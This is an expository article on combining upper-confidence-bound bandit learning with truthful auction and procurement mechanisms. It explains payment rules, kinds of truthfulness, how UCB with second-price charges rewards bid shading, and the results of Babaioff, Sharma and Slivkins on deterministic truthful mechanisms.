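# Upper-confidence-bound learning in truthful auctions and procurement

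## Auctions, bandit learning and the meaning of truthfulness

An auctioneer who sells advertising space beside search results wants to show the advertisement that produces the most value. An advertisement's value depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which only the advertiser knows, and on how often users click, which nobody knows until the auctioneer has shown the advertisement many times. A buyer choosing among suppliers faces a similar problem. Each supplier knows its own costs, and the buyer learns how good a supplier's work is only by hiring it.

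Mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for self-interested participants, has produced auctions in which nobody gains by misstating a value. Multi-armed bandit algorithms learn by trial while losing close to as little reward as possible, and upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms are among the best known. When an auctioneer combines the two, bids may help to decide which advertisement to try next. A bid then also affects what the auctioneer learns, and through that who wins later and at what price. An advertiser may therefore profit from a false bid even though nobody could gain by lying in any single round taken alone.

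### The model

Most of this work uses a simple model that Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) built in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* to isolate the conflict between learning and strategic bidding. There are $k \geq 2$ advertisers, or agents, each with one advertisement. Agent $i$ has a private value $v_i$ for each click. Before the first round, each agent submits a single bid $b_i$, which may differ from $v_i$. In each of the $T$ rounds, the allocation rule picks one agent based on the bids and the clicks observed so far, shows that agent's advertisement to a user, and records whether the user clicked. After round $T$, the payment rule sets the amount $P_i$ that agent $i$ owes. If agent $i$ received $C_i$ clicks, its utility is $v_i C_i - P_i$.

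Users click on agent $i$'s advertisement with a fixed probability $\mu_i$, the click-through rate (CTR), independently in every round. Neither the auctioneer nor the agents have any prior information about these rates. The click realisation is a table, imagined as fixed in advance, with a row for each agent and a column for each round. An entry of 1 means that the user in that round would click on that agent's advertisement if it were shown. In each round the auctioneer sees only the entry for the advertisement shown, so the allocation and payment rules can use only those entries of the table.

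The model simplifies real advertising auctions, which have several slots, changing values and bids that advertisers revise all day. Some of these simplifications do little to limit the results. Collecting payments only at the end makes the auctioneer's task easier, so impossibility results proved in this model are stronger. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also note that their negative results hold for agents whose values and bids change from round to round.

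The auctioneer's goal in the model is to maximize welfare, the total value that all parties get. Payments cancel out in this total. If a click is worth 5 to an advertiser who pays 3 for it, the advertiser gains 2 and the auctioneer 3; at a price of 4, they gain 1 and 4, and the total is still 5. Welfare therefore depends only on the allocation rule, and payments matter only because they change how agents bid. A real auctioneer may care more about revenue, but Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins argue for welfare because advertising platforms compete with one another, and a platform that leaves advertisers better off attracts more of them.

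Regret measures how much welfare the auctioneer loses through not knowing the click-through rates. It compares the allocation rule, under honest bids, with the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R(T) \;=\; T\,\max_i v_i\mu_i \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i(t)}\,\mu_{i(t)}\right],$$

where $i(t)$ is the agent shown in round $t$. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 1.00 and has a CTR of 10 per cent, while a rival values a click at 0.50 and has a CTR of 16 per cent. Showing them yields 0.10 and 0.08 per round on average, so the first is the better choice even though users click on the rival more often. The difference of 0.02 is the gap, and an auctioneer who shows the rival 1,000 times along the way has a regret of 20. Regret bounds that mention the gap assume values scaled so that the largest possible one is 1.

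### Learning by optimism

If bids are honest, the remaining problem is a bandit problem. The name comes from a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player tries one machine at a time and sees only that machine's payout, so they must divide their plays between learning which machine is best and playing the one that looks best so far.

The simplest method is explore-then-commit, which tries each of the $k$ options $N$ times and then stays with the one that has the highest average. Slivkins (2019) analyses its regret in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. Exploration can lose up to $kN$. After $N$ trials an average is typically off by something like $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, so committing to the wrong option can lose up to about $T\sqrt{\log T/N}$ more. Choosing $N$ to balance the two losses gives regret of order $T^{2/3}(k\log T)^{1/3}$. The method's weakness is that its exploration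 schedule is fixed, so it keeps testing an option even after the results have been clearly poor.

UCB1 has no schedule. It tries every option once, and from then on picks in each round the option with the highest UCB index,

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\log T}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ counts how often the auctioneer has shown option $i$ so far and $\hat\mu_i$ is the share of those showings that produced a click. This is the version in Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*. The original, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, has the smaller bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, with the current round $t$ in place of $T$. The constant does not affect how regret grows. Putting $T$ under the root makes every choice a function of the agents' records alone, whatever the round number, and the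 incentive proofs of Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins need that.

The index is based on optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this principle in general form, which is to assume that each option is as good as the data still permit and choose the best on that assumption. An option can have a high index because its average is high, in which case showing it is probably right, or because the auctioneer has rarely shown it, in which case showing it is informative. For example, with $T = 10{,}000$ and natural logarithms, advertisement A, with 1,000 showings and 100 clicks, has an index of $0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37$. Advertisement B, with 400 showings and 24 clicks, has an index of $0.06 + 0.43 = 0.49$, so UCB1 shows B despite its lower average. B's bonus shrinks with every showing, so if its click rate stays at 6 per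 cent, A will eventually have the higher index again.

The proof that this works is short. Slivkins uses the bonus $r_i = \sqrt{2\log T/n_i}$ and first shows that, with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every average stays within its bonus of the true rate throughout the run. Suppose that this holds and that UCB1 picks option $i$, whose true rate falls short of the best rate $\mu^*$ by $\Delta_i$. The index of $i$ is then at most $\mu_i + 2r_i$, while the index of the best option is at least $\mu^*$. Since $i$ had the higher index, $\mu_i + 2r_i \geq \mu^*$, which is to say $\Delta_i \leq 2r_i$. Solving for $n_i$, UCB1 stops picking $i$ after roughly $8\log T/\Delta_i^2$ showings. Each of them loses $\Delta_i$, so option $i$ contributes about $8\log T/\Delta_i$ to regret, and $k$ options together contribute at most the order of

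$$\frac{k}{\text{gap}}\,\log T.$$

This bound becomes very large when the gap is tiny, even though choosing the slightly worse option loses little each round. A threshold $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for any gap. Choosing options within $\varepsilon$ of the best adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and choosing the others adds at most the order of $(k/\varepsilon)\log T$. Setting $\varepsilon = \sqrt{k\log T/T}$ balances the two terms and gives a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$.

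Auer and colleagues give the logarithmic bound with its constants as $8\sum_i \ln T/\Delta_i + (1+\pi^2/3)\sum_i \Delta_i$. This guarantee is useful mainly over long horizons. For two options 0.1 apart, the bound is about 737 over 10,000 rounds, while always choosing the wrong option would lose only 1,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 1,106, compared with a loss of 100,000 from always choosing the wrong option.

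No algorithm can do much better than UCB1. Every bandit algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{kT}$ on some instance, so UCB1's worst case is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the optimum. Lai and Robbins had also shown in 1985 that for a fixed gap, regret must grow at least logarithmically. At a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB1's $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while explore-then-commit's $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

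The auctioneer wants to choose the agent with the largest $v_i\mu_i$ but sees only the bid $b_i$, so it values each click on agent $i$'s advertisement at $b_i$. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins give UCB1 a reward of $b_i/b_{\max}$ per click, where $b_{\max}$ is the highest permitted bid, so the average scales with the bid but the bonus does not. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also mention multiplying the whole index by the bid. The two methods can pick different winners. In the example above, suppose A bids 1 and B bids 0.5, with 1 the highest permitted bid. If the bid weights only the clicks, B's index is $0.03 + 0.43 = 0.46$, which still beats A's 0.37. If the bid weights the whole index, B's falls to about 0.24 and A wins.

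### Prices that make honesty the best bid

In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is 1, an agent who values the item at 1.5 wins with any bid above 1, pays 1 and gains 0.5. Bidding below 1 would forfeit that gain. An agent who values the item at 0.8 can win only by bidding above 1, and would then pay 1 for something worth 0.8 to her. In both cases the honest bid is at least as good as any other, because the winner pays the critical payment, the threshold at which she just wins, and her own bid does not affect that threshold. If the winner paid her own bid instead, the agent with value 1.5 would do better to bid just over 1.

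Roger Myerson extended this reasoning in 1981 to other ways of allocating a single item, and Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001), to any problem in which a single private number describes each agent. Hold the other bids fixed and let $A_i(u)$ be the amount agent $i$ receives when bidding $u$. For a single item that amount is 0 or 1, for a lottery it is a probability, and for an advertising auction it is a number of clicks. Some payment rule makes the allocation rule truthful exactly when the allocation rule is monotone, meaning that $A_i(u)$ never falls as $u$ rises. If an agent who bids zero pays zero, the payment must be

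$$P_i(b_i) \;=\; b_i\,A_i(b_i) \;-\; \int_0^{b_i} A_i(u)\,du .$$

Both statements follow from comparing two possible values $x < y$. Let $D$ be the extra charge for bidding $y$ instead of $x$, and $\Delta A$ the extra amount received. An agent with value $x$ must not gain by bidding $y$, so $x\,\Delta A \leq D$. An agent with value $y$ must not gain by bidding $x$, so $D \leq y\,\Delta A$. Both can hold only if $\Delta A$ is not negative, which is monotonicity. When $x$ and $y$ are close, the two bounds on $D$ nearly coincide, so any extra amount an agent gets by raising her bid past $u$ must cost her $u$ per unit. Adding up these charges from zero to $b_i$ gives the formula. Under it, an agent cannot gain by misreporting her value, because overbidding buys only units priced above her value and underbidding gives up only units priced below it.

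Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, argue that earlier work had not properly proved that the payment rule is unique, and they give an elementary proof that it is.

For one item and a rival bid of 1, $A_i(u)$ is 0 below 1 and 1 above it. An agent who bids 3 pays $3 \times 1$ minus the integral of $A_i$ from 0 to 3, or $3 - 2 = 1$. If she bids 1.2, she pays $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$, and if she bids 0.9, she loses and pays nothing. These are the payments of a second-price auction. Whenever an allocation is all or nothing and involves no randomness, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) writes out this special case for auctions of space in a blockchain's blocks.

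With clicks, the allocation usually rises in steps as the bid increases. For example, an advertiser might receive no clicks at bids below 0.5, 10 clicks at bids between 0.5 and 1, and 30 clicks at bids above 1. If she bids 2, she pays $2 \times 30 - (10 \times 0.5 + 30 \times 1) = 25$. This is the same as charging her for each click at the lowest bid that would have earned it, so 0.5 for each of the first 10 clicks and 1 for each of the next 20. To compute this payment, the auctioneer needs to know how many clicks she would have received at lower bids, which may depend on clicks that nobody observed.

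### Kinds of truthfulness

A mechanism is truthful when each agent does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report. This definition is complete for a single sale without chance events. In the bandit model, the outcome also depends on which users click and sometimes on the mechanism's own random draws, so when claiming truthfulness one has to specify which of these it averages over.

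| Property | What it requires | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful for every click realisation | Honesty is best for every possible table of clicks; if the mechanism randomises, in expectation over its own draws | Ex-post truthful |
| Truthful on average over clicks | Honesty is best in expectation over the random clicks, whatever the CTRs | Stochastically truthful |
| Truthful on average over the mechanism's own randomness | Honesty is best in expectation over the mechanism's draws, though perhaps not for each draw | Truthful in expectation; if it holds for each draw, universally truthful |
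| Approximately truthful | No misreport raises an agent's expected total utility by more than a stated deviation gain $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$-truthful |
| Individually rational | An honest agent never ends with negative utility | Voluntary participation |
| No payments to bidders | No advertiser's charge is ever negative | No positive transfers |

Truthfulness for every click realisation is the strictest way to treat clicks. An agent who bids honestly under such a mechanism has no reason to regret it after seeing the clicks. This holds whatever her attitude to risk in the clicks or her beliefs about click-through rates, and even if the rates drift over time. Under truthfulness on average over clicks, honesty is best only for an agent's average result, so a risk-averse agent may have a reason to misstate her value.

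Averaging over the mechanism's own random draws is easier to defend than averaging over clicks. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins point out that the designer fully controls the mechanism's draws, whereas the randomness of clicks is a modelling assumption on which agents and auctioneer may disagree. A mechanism can average over its own draws and still be truthful for every realisation of the clicks.

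In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026), the deviation gain $\varepsilon$ of an approximately truthful mechanism is a total over all rounds, so the gain per round is $\varepsilon/T$. A bidder who can compute a lie that gains 50 over 10,000 rounds collects the full 50, even though this is only 0.005 per round. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins are wary of approximate truthfulness because an agent may find even a small gain worth taking, perhaps through a large misreport, and may have more to gain from deviating if she expects others to deviate. They accept the weaker guarantee where it is reasonable to assume that agents lie only for substantial gains.

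If an agent who bids zero pays nothing, the payment formula keeps each agent's charge between zero and her bid times what she received. An honest agent therefore cannot lose, which makes the mechanism individually rational, and the auctioneer never pays bidders. Here too it matters whether individual rationality holds in every run or only on average. A mechanism that is individually rational in expectation can still, in an unlucky run, charge an honest advertiser far more than her allocation was worth to her, and that risk might keep cautious advertisers away.

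### Buying instead of selling

In procurement the agents are suppliers with private costs, and money flows from the buyer to them. The temptation runs the other way as well, towards overstating a cost. Archer and Tardos stated their theorem for this case: a truthful payment rule exists exactly when the work an agent receives, $w_i(b_i)$, never rises as her reported cost $b_i$ rises. The payment to her is

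$$P_i(b_i) \;=\; h_i + b_i\,w_i(b_i) - \int_0^{b_i} w_i(u)\,du ,$$

where $h_i$ may depend on the other reports but not on her own. That free term now does real work. With $h_i = 0$ an honest supplier would lose money, since the payment would cover her costs minus the integral. If costs cannot exceed 1, setting $h_i$ equal to the integral of $w_i$ from 0 to 1 turns the payment into $b_i w_i(b_i) + \int_{b_i}^{1} w_i(u)\,du$, which is her reported cost plus a margin that is never negative.

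Chen and colleagues study a buyer who gets an average value of $\mu_i$ each time supplier $i$ does the job, at a cost of $c_i$ to the supplier. The surplus per round is $\mu_i - c_i$, so the UCB index is the estimated value plus the bonus minus the reported cost, and the report is not a weight on clicks. The buyer may hire no one, for a surplus of zero, and regret compares the buyer's choices with hiring the best supplier or no one, whichever is better.

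Suppose the buyer already knows that one supplier's work is worth 0.9 and a rival's is worth 0.7, and the suppliers report costs of 0.3 and 0.4. The first supplier gets the job because her surplus is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.3. She would win with any report below 0.6, where her surplus falls to the rival's 0.3, so her critical payment is 0.6. The integral gives the same payment, her cost of 0.3 plus a margin of 0.3. She would still be paid 0.6 if she reported 0.5, but she would lose the job if she reported 0.65.

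## Why UCB with second-price charges rewards misreporting (before 2009)

The obvious way to add prices to UCB is to hold a second-price auction in every round, with UCB indices standing in for the unknown click-through rates. The auctioneer computes an index $I_i$ for each agent from past clicks, shows the agent with the highest $b_i I_i$, and charges that agent the critical payment for each click. If $j$ is the runner-up, the winner $i$ pays

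$$\frac{b_j I_j}{I_i} \quad \text{per click.}$$

Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, analyse this mechanism with each advertisement shown once for free at the start. It is truthful within a single round because the indices depend only on earlier rounds, so an agent's current bid cannot change them. Zhang and Luo (2023), in *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, call this property instantaneous truthfulness. It is enough to make agents bid truthfully if they ignore future rounds, but an agent who cares about her total payoff over many rounds can do better by lying.

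### An example with two agents

Suppose agents A and B both value a unit of click reward at 1. To remove randomness, assume each showing of A yields exactly 0.6 units and each showing of B exactly 0.5. An agent's index is its average reward plus $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times it has been shown so far. The auctioneer has shown each agent once, in rounds 1 and 2, and B always bids 1. The table shows rounds 3 to 6, first with A bidding honestly and then with A bidding 0.9 throughout. Indices in the table include the bid, and prices are per unit of reward.

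| A's bid | Round | A's index | B's index | Winner | Price | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 1.100 | 1.000 | A | 0.909 | 0.055 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.954 | 1.000 | B | 0.954 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.954 | 0.854 | A | 0.895 | 0.063 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.889 | 0.854 | A | 0.960 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.990 | 1.000 | B | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.990 | 0.854 | A | 0.776 | 0.134 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.858 | 0.854 | A | 0.895 | 0.063 |
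| 0.9 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.854 | B | 0.937 | 0 |

An honest A wins three rounds and gains about 0.141. With the lower bid she wins only two and gains about 0.197.

A's lie forfeits a gain of 0.055 in round 3 but benefits her in round 4. B's second showing has shrunk its bonus and lowered its index from 1.000 to 0.854, and that index sets A's price. After round 4 the auctioneer has shown each agent twice whether or not A lied, so round 5 is the same in both cases. Up to that point, the lie has only reversed the order of their turns, and going second gains A an extra 0.080. Her low bid then loses her round 6, which is worth 0.024. If she could change her bid between rounds, she would bid 0.9 in round 3 and honestly afterwards, for a total of 0.221.

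The misreport lowers the auctioneer's revenue over the four rounds from 2.136 to 1.966. It also lowers welfare from 2.3 to 2.2, because the weaker advertisement gets an extra showing. B gains slightly more too, 0.036 instead of 0.023.

### From a bid to a later price

This manipulation works only if a bid influences whom the auctioneer samples and the samples influence later choices or prices. In the example, A's low bid gave B the sample in round 3. That sample let A win round 4 and kept the price low.

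Removing either connection solves the problem. Devanur and Kakade (2009) observe in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* that a second-price auction on weighted bids is truthful for any sequence of clicks and any number of rounds if the weights do not depend on the bids. If the auctioneer froze the indices at 1.1 and 1.0 after round 2, samples would no longer affect prices. An honest A would then win all four rounds at a price of 0.909 and gain 0.218, while an A who bid 0.9 would win nothing. The auctioneer could instead keep updating the indices, but only with clicks from rounds in which the bids did not affect the choice of winner, so bids could not affect what the auctioneer learned. UCB does neither, since it learns from every round and uses the bids in every choice.

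The price also falls as the winner's own index rises, because that index is in the denominator. Feng and colleagues give the example of two advertisements with a CTR of 0.5, worth 1 and 2 per click to their owners. If the auctioneer estimates the first CTR correctly but the second at 0.8, the second advertisement still wins, but its price per click falls from 1 to 0.625. An agent whom the auctioneer has rarely shown keeps a large bonus, which lowers the price she pays when she next wins. Losing a round can therefore help her in two ways, by shrinking the rival's index and by keeping her own high.

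Here these effects get worse as the bonuses shrink. UCB shows B whenever B's index exceeds A's bid-weighted index, so B's index never stays far below it. A's price is B's index divided by A's unweighted index, so it ends up close to A's own bid. In the long run the "second price" behaves almost like a first price, which rewards underbidding. By the time the auctioneer has shown an honest A 1,000 times, it has shown B only 19 times, and A pays 0.998 per unit for her next showing and earns about 0.001 from it. If A has bid 0.9 from the start, B has had 86 showings by the corresponding point, and A pays 0.899 and earns about 0.060. By giving up a few dozen rounds, she turns a negligible profit per showing into a steady one, so her gain from lying grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

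The main theorem of Feng and colleagues shows the same effect from the seller's side. They measure regret in revenue, relative to a second-price auction run with known click-through rates. When values are fixed and the best advertisement leads by a constant gap, their regret is negative and of order $T$, so the auctioneer earns more than it would with full knowledge. Their proof shows that UCB leaves the runner-up's estimate well above the truth, which raises the price the winner pays. But the theorem assumes that bidders think only of the current round. The extra revenue comes out of the winner's profit, which gives a bidder who plans ahead a motive to shade her bid. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such bidders would game the early rounds and design a separate mechanism for them.

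Zhang and Luo deliberately settle for instantaneous truthfulness because click-through rates in their setting vary with the user's query, which bidders do not control, and because they regard mechanisms that stop learning after a fixed period as impractical. Those are fair objections to the alternative, but A in the example needed to control only who got the next showing, not the queries. Their revenue guarantee holds for arbitrary bids, including strategic ones, but they compute its benchmark from the submitted bids. If everyone shades their bids, the benchmark falls too, so the guarantee does not measure the lost revenue.

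### An early claim of truthfulness

The first attempt at a truthful bandit auction came from Gonen and Pavlov (2007), in *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*. They used successive elimination, a relative of UCB that also works with confidence intervals. In the version with one advertising slot, advertisers bid once, and the auctioneer then shows each remaining advertiser in turn. After stage $l$ it multiplies each bid by the estimated CTR and drops every advertiser whose product trails the leader's by at least $2\gamma_l$, where

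$$\gamma_l = \sqrt{\frac{\log(c\,n\,l^2/\delta)}{l}},$$

Here $n$ is the number of advertisers, $\delta$ is a permitted probability of error and $c$ is a constant. When one advertiser is left, she gets all remaining rounds. An advertiser whose ad is clicked pays the next-best rival's bid times that rival's estimated CTR, divided by her own estimated CTR. The full mechanism handles several slots of different quality.

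Gonen and Pavlov claimed that this auction was truthful with high probability and in expectation. They knew that it could not always be truthful, because an advertiser whose CTR the auctioneer had underestimated could raise her bid to compensate. They made such errors rare by choosing a large $c$. For the remaining cases, they argued that honesty was best in each round and inferred that it was best overall, reasoning that no advertiser could profit by giving up utility in one round to gain it in another. The example of A and B shows that this inference is invalid, because A gives up 0.055 in round 3 and more than recovers it in round 4. Large samples do not fix this, because the bids help determine which samples the auctioneer takes.

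In this auction, an advertiser's bid affects when her rivals drop out, and the auctioneer stops updating a rival's estimated CTR once that rival drops out. Suppose the last remaining rival's measured CTR is 0.10 after one stage and 0.12 some stages later. If a higher bid from the eventual winner would remove the rival at the earlier stage, her price for the rest of the run would be based on 0.10 instead of 0.12. She would have to foresee the clicks to choose that bid. However, a mechanism that is truthful for nearly all click realisations must rule out such gains in nearly all of them, and measured CTRs fluctuate in almost every run.

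Two papers in 2009 corrected the claim. Devanur and Kakade state that the auction is not truthful even with a single slot. They explain that the payments needed to make its allocation rule truthful depend on clicks the auctioneer never observed. If the winner had bid less, her rival might have stayed in longer and received clicks in rounds when the rival's advertisement was not actually shown. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also write that the mechanism lacks the claimed properties, and that they confirmed this with Gonen and Pavlov in personal communication.

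Gonen and Pavlov tried a weaker guarantee in *An adaptive sponsored search mechanism δ-gain truthful in valuation, time, and budget* (2007), where advertisers also have budgets and come and go. They concluded that truthfulness in the usual sense was impossible in this setting, so they bounded the amount $\delta$ that an advertiser could add to its utility by lying, arguing that few advertisers would bother to strategise for a small gain. But their *Adaptive incentive-compatible sponsored search auction* (2009) repeated the original claim.

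Chen and colleagues find a similar gap in a 2026 proof by Patra and others, for a reverse auction that selects among providers of language models. One step of the proof treats the value estimates as independent of the bids, although the bids help decide which providers the buyer explores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proof does not establish that the mechanism is exactly truthful, though it might still be approximately truthful.

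### Paying per action

*Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2008) studies a different advertising contract, pay-per-action, in which the advertiser owes money only when a user buys something or fills in a form. She need not work out in advance what a click is worth, and fraudulent clicks do her less harm. But the platform can observe clicks and not sales, so it has to rely on the advertiser to report what each showing of the ad brought in, and she could under-report.

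In their model an agent who receives the item in round $t$ learns her utility from it and then reports a figure, true or not. The mechanism explores with probability $\eta(t)$, giving the item free of charge to an agent chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it exploits, giving the item to the agent with the highest estimated utility. An ordinary second price would sometimes charge an agent more than the item turned out to be worth to her, while waiving the charge after a low report would invite low reports. Nazerzadeh and colleagues therefore charge for past items and revise the charges as estimates improve. When agent $i$ wins an exploitation round $t$, her payment brings her running total to

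$$\sum_{s<t} y_{i,s}\,\min\{\hat\gamma_s(t),\; \hat\mu_{i,s}(s)\},$$

where $y_{i,s}$ is 1 if she won round $s$ by exploitation and 0 otherwise, $\hat\gamma_s(t)$ is the best rival's utility in round $s$ as estimated with the data available at round $t$, and $\hat\mu_{i,s}(s)$ is her own estimate at the time she won.

For example, suppose an agent wins exploitation rounds 10, 15 and 20, and her own estimate is 0.30 in round 10 and 0.28 in round 15. She pays nothing in round 10. If the best rival's estimate is 0.20 in round 15, she pays 0.20 in that round for her win in round 10. If the rival's estimate has risen to 0.25 by round 20, her total for rounds 10 and 15 should be 0.50, so she pays another 0.30, of which 0.25 is for round 15 and 0.05 corrects the charge for round 10. If the rival's estimate had fallen far enough instead, she would have received a credit. At any point, she has not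 yet paid for her most recent win.

The guarantees are asymptotic. Let $U_i(T)$ be agent $i$'s expected profit over $T$ rounds when everyone is honest, and $\tilde U_i(T)$ the most she could expect from any other strategy while the others stay honest. Nazerzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$\tilde U_i(T) - U_i(T) = o(U_i(T)),$$

so the gain from lying becomes a vanishing fraction of honest profit. This makes honesty an approximate equilibrium, which is weaker than truthfulness whatever the others report, and the gain itself may keep growing. They prove in the same sense that an honest agent does not lose on average and that the welfare loss is a vanishing share of the total.

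The proof relies on the items given away free during exploration. An honest agent earns at least about her $1/n$ share of their value. Lying can increase her earnings by at most the order of the accumulated estimation errors plus the value of one unpaid item, because exploration ignores reports and keeps the estimates of her rivals accurate whatever she does. The theorem therefore requires the estimation errors to be negligible relative to the value of the free items, which sets a minimum rate of exploration. It also requires the value of the free items to be negligible relative to total welfare, which sets a maximum rate.

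When each agent's utilities are independent draws from a fixed distribution on $[0,1]$, the exploration rate $\eta(t) = \min\{1,\; n\,t^{-\epsilon}\ln^{1+\epsilon} t\}$ meets both conditions for $0 < \epsilon \le 1/3$. Accumulated errors are then of order $T^{(1+\epsilon)/2}$, and the free items each agent receives are worth on the order of $T^{1-\epsilon}\ln^{1+\epsilon}T$. At $\epsilon = 1/3$ both grow as $T^{2/3}$ apart from the logarithmic factor, which is all that keeps the possible gain from lying small relative to honest profit. Exploration then also reduces welfare by the order of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, as it does in explore-then-commit. These asymptotic rates describe the mechanism only after a very large number of rounds. Even at $\epsilon = 1/3$, which gives the least exploration in this family, a mechanism with two agents still gives the item away at random in about two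 thirds of rounds around the millionth, and one with four agents still does so in every round.

Nazerzadeh and colleagues also study utilities whose expected values evolve like independent Brownian motions reflected at zero. The mechanism then uses an agent's latest report as its estimate. The same limit of $1/3$ applies to $\epsilon$, and the exploration rate has a slightly larger logarithmic factor. In both settings an agent's total payments never exceed the total utility she has reported, so in every run an honest agent pays no more than the utility she has received.

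The mechanism needs no prior distribution over utilities, unlike the exactly incentive-compatible dynamic mechanisms of the same period. It does require a fixed set of agents whose utilities evolve independently of one another. The fixed set matters because newcomers receive free items, so an advertiser might profit by registering under several names. Nazerzadeh and colleagues suggest a per-click charge for advertisers without a reliable history.

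Shen, Wang and Zuo (2018) later proved in *Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-action Payments* that, when advertisers pay per action, no non-trivial auction can be exactly incentive compatible and also guarantee that an honest advertiser never ends a run with a loss.

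## What a deterministic truthful mechanism must look like (2009)

The payments that would have made Gonen and Pavlov's auction truthful depend on clicks that the auctioneer never observed. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins showed how widely this problem arises and used it to derive the form a deterministic mechanism must take to be truthful for every click realisation. A deterministic mechanism makes no random draws, so the bids and clicks determine every choice and charge.

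### Payments that depend on unseen clicks

An agent pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would have earned it, so the auctioneer has to know which clicks she would have received at every lower bid. In an ordinary auction, it can rerun the allocation rule with those bids. This may not work in a bandit auction, because a lower bid may give an early round to a rival, and the auctioneer cannot see whether a user would have clicked on the rival's advertisement.

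Two advertisers and two rounds are enough to produce the problem. Suppose the auctioneer already knows how often users click on A's advertisement and is still learning about B's. In round 1, the auctioneer shows the higher bidder's advertisement. If that is B's and it gets no click, the auctioneer halves B's bid before comparing the bids again in round 2. Otherwise it compares them unchanged. Suppose also that B bids 1 and that users would click on A's advertisement in either round. The number of clicks A gets then depends on her bid and on whether users would click on B's advertisement if it were shown in round 1.

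| A's bid | A's clicks if B's entry is "no click" | A's clicks if B's entry is "click" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Correct payment at a bid of 3** | **1.5** | **2** |

Suppose A bids 3, wins both rounds and gets two clicks. If B's entry is a click, no bid below 1 would have earned A anything, so she owes 1 for each click. If B's entry is "no click", a bid just over 0.5 would have earned her one click in round 2, so she owes 0.5 for one click and 1 for the other. Because the auctioneer showed A in both rounds, it cannot tell which amount she owes.

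The mechanism must charge A the same amount $p$ in both cases, but no $p$ makes honesty her best choice in both. If B's entry is "no click" and A's value is barely above 1, an honest A gains about $2 - p$, while a bid of 0.9 would get her one click at a price of 0.5, for a gain of about 0.5. Honesty is therefore best only if $p$ is at most 1.5. If B's entry is a click and A's value is barely below 1, an honest A gains nothing, while a bid above 1 would gain her about $2 - p$, so $p$ must be at least 2. A does not know B's entry when she bids, but truthfulness for every click realisation requires that no lie would have gained her more in hindsight.

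Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins call this lack of information the informational obstacle. In the example, A's clicks never fall as her bid rises, and neither do B's, so an auctioneer who could look up the whole click realisation could set truthful prices.

### Why a higher bid must never lose a round

Ordinary monotonicity concerns only an agent's total number of clicks. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins show that bandit auctions need a stronger property, pointwise monotonicity. An allocation rule is pointwise monotone if, for every click realisation, an agent who wins a round would still win it with a higher bid when the other bids stay the same.

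A rule can be monotone in total clicks without being pointwise monotone. Suppose an advertiser who bids between 0.5 and 1 wins only round 2. If she bids more than 1, she wins round 1, and she wins round 2 only if round 1 brought no click. Raising her bid above 1 never reduces her number of clicks, but it can make her lose round 2. Say she bids 2 and gets a click in round 1. If a user would also have clicked on her advertisement in round 2, a bid just over 0.5 would have earned her one click, so her correct payment is 0.5. Otherwise, her correct payment is 1. The auctioneer cannot tell which payment is correct, because it showed someone else's advertisement in round 2.

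The general proof has the same structure. Suppose an agent would lose round $t$ by raising her bid from $b$ to $b^+$. Compare two click realisations that differ only in whether she would be clicked if shown in round $t$, with no clicks for anyone afterwards. If she bids $b^+$, the auctioneer does not show her in round $t$, so it sees the same clicks in both cases and must charge her the same amount. But at bids near $b$ she would win round $t$ and get one more click under the realisation with the click, and she would not get fewer under it at any other bid. The integral in the payment formula is therefore larger for that realisation, so the correct payments differ.

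The phrase "at bids near $b$" relies on the technical assumption that the rule is non-degenerate. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins call a rule non-degenerate if, roughly, any choice it makes at one bid also occurs throughout an interval of bids around it. A choice made only at a single bid cannot affect payments, because it adds nothing to the integral that determines them.

### Exploration that ignores the bids

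A bandit algorithm explores when it gathers information that may change its later choices. Formally, for a fixed click realisation, a round is influential if, for some bids, flipping the click entry of the agent who wins it would change who wins a later round. That later round is the influenced round, and the agents who win it before and after the flip are the influenced agents. An allocation rule is exploration-separated if the bids never affect who wins an influential round.

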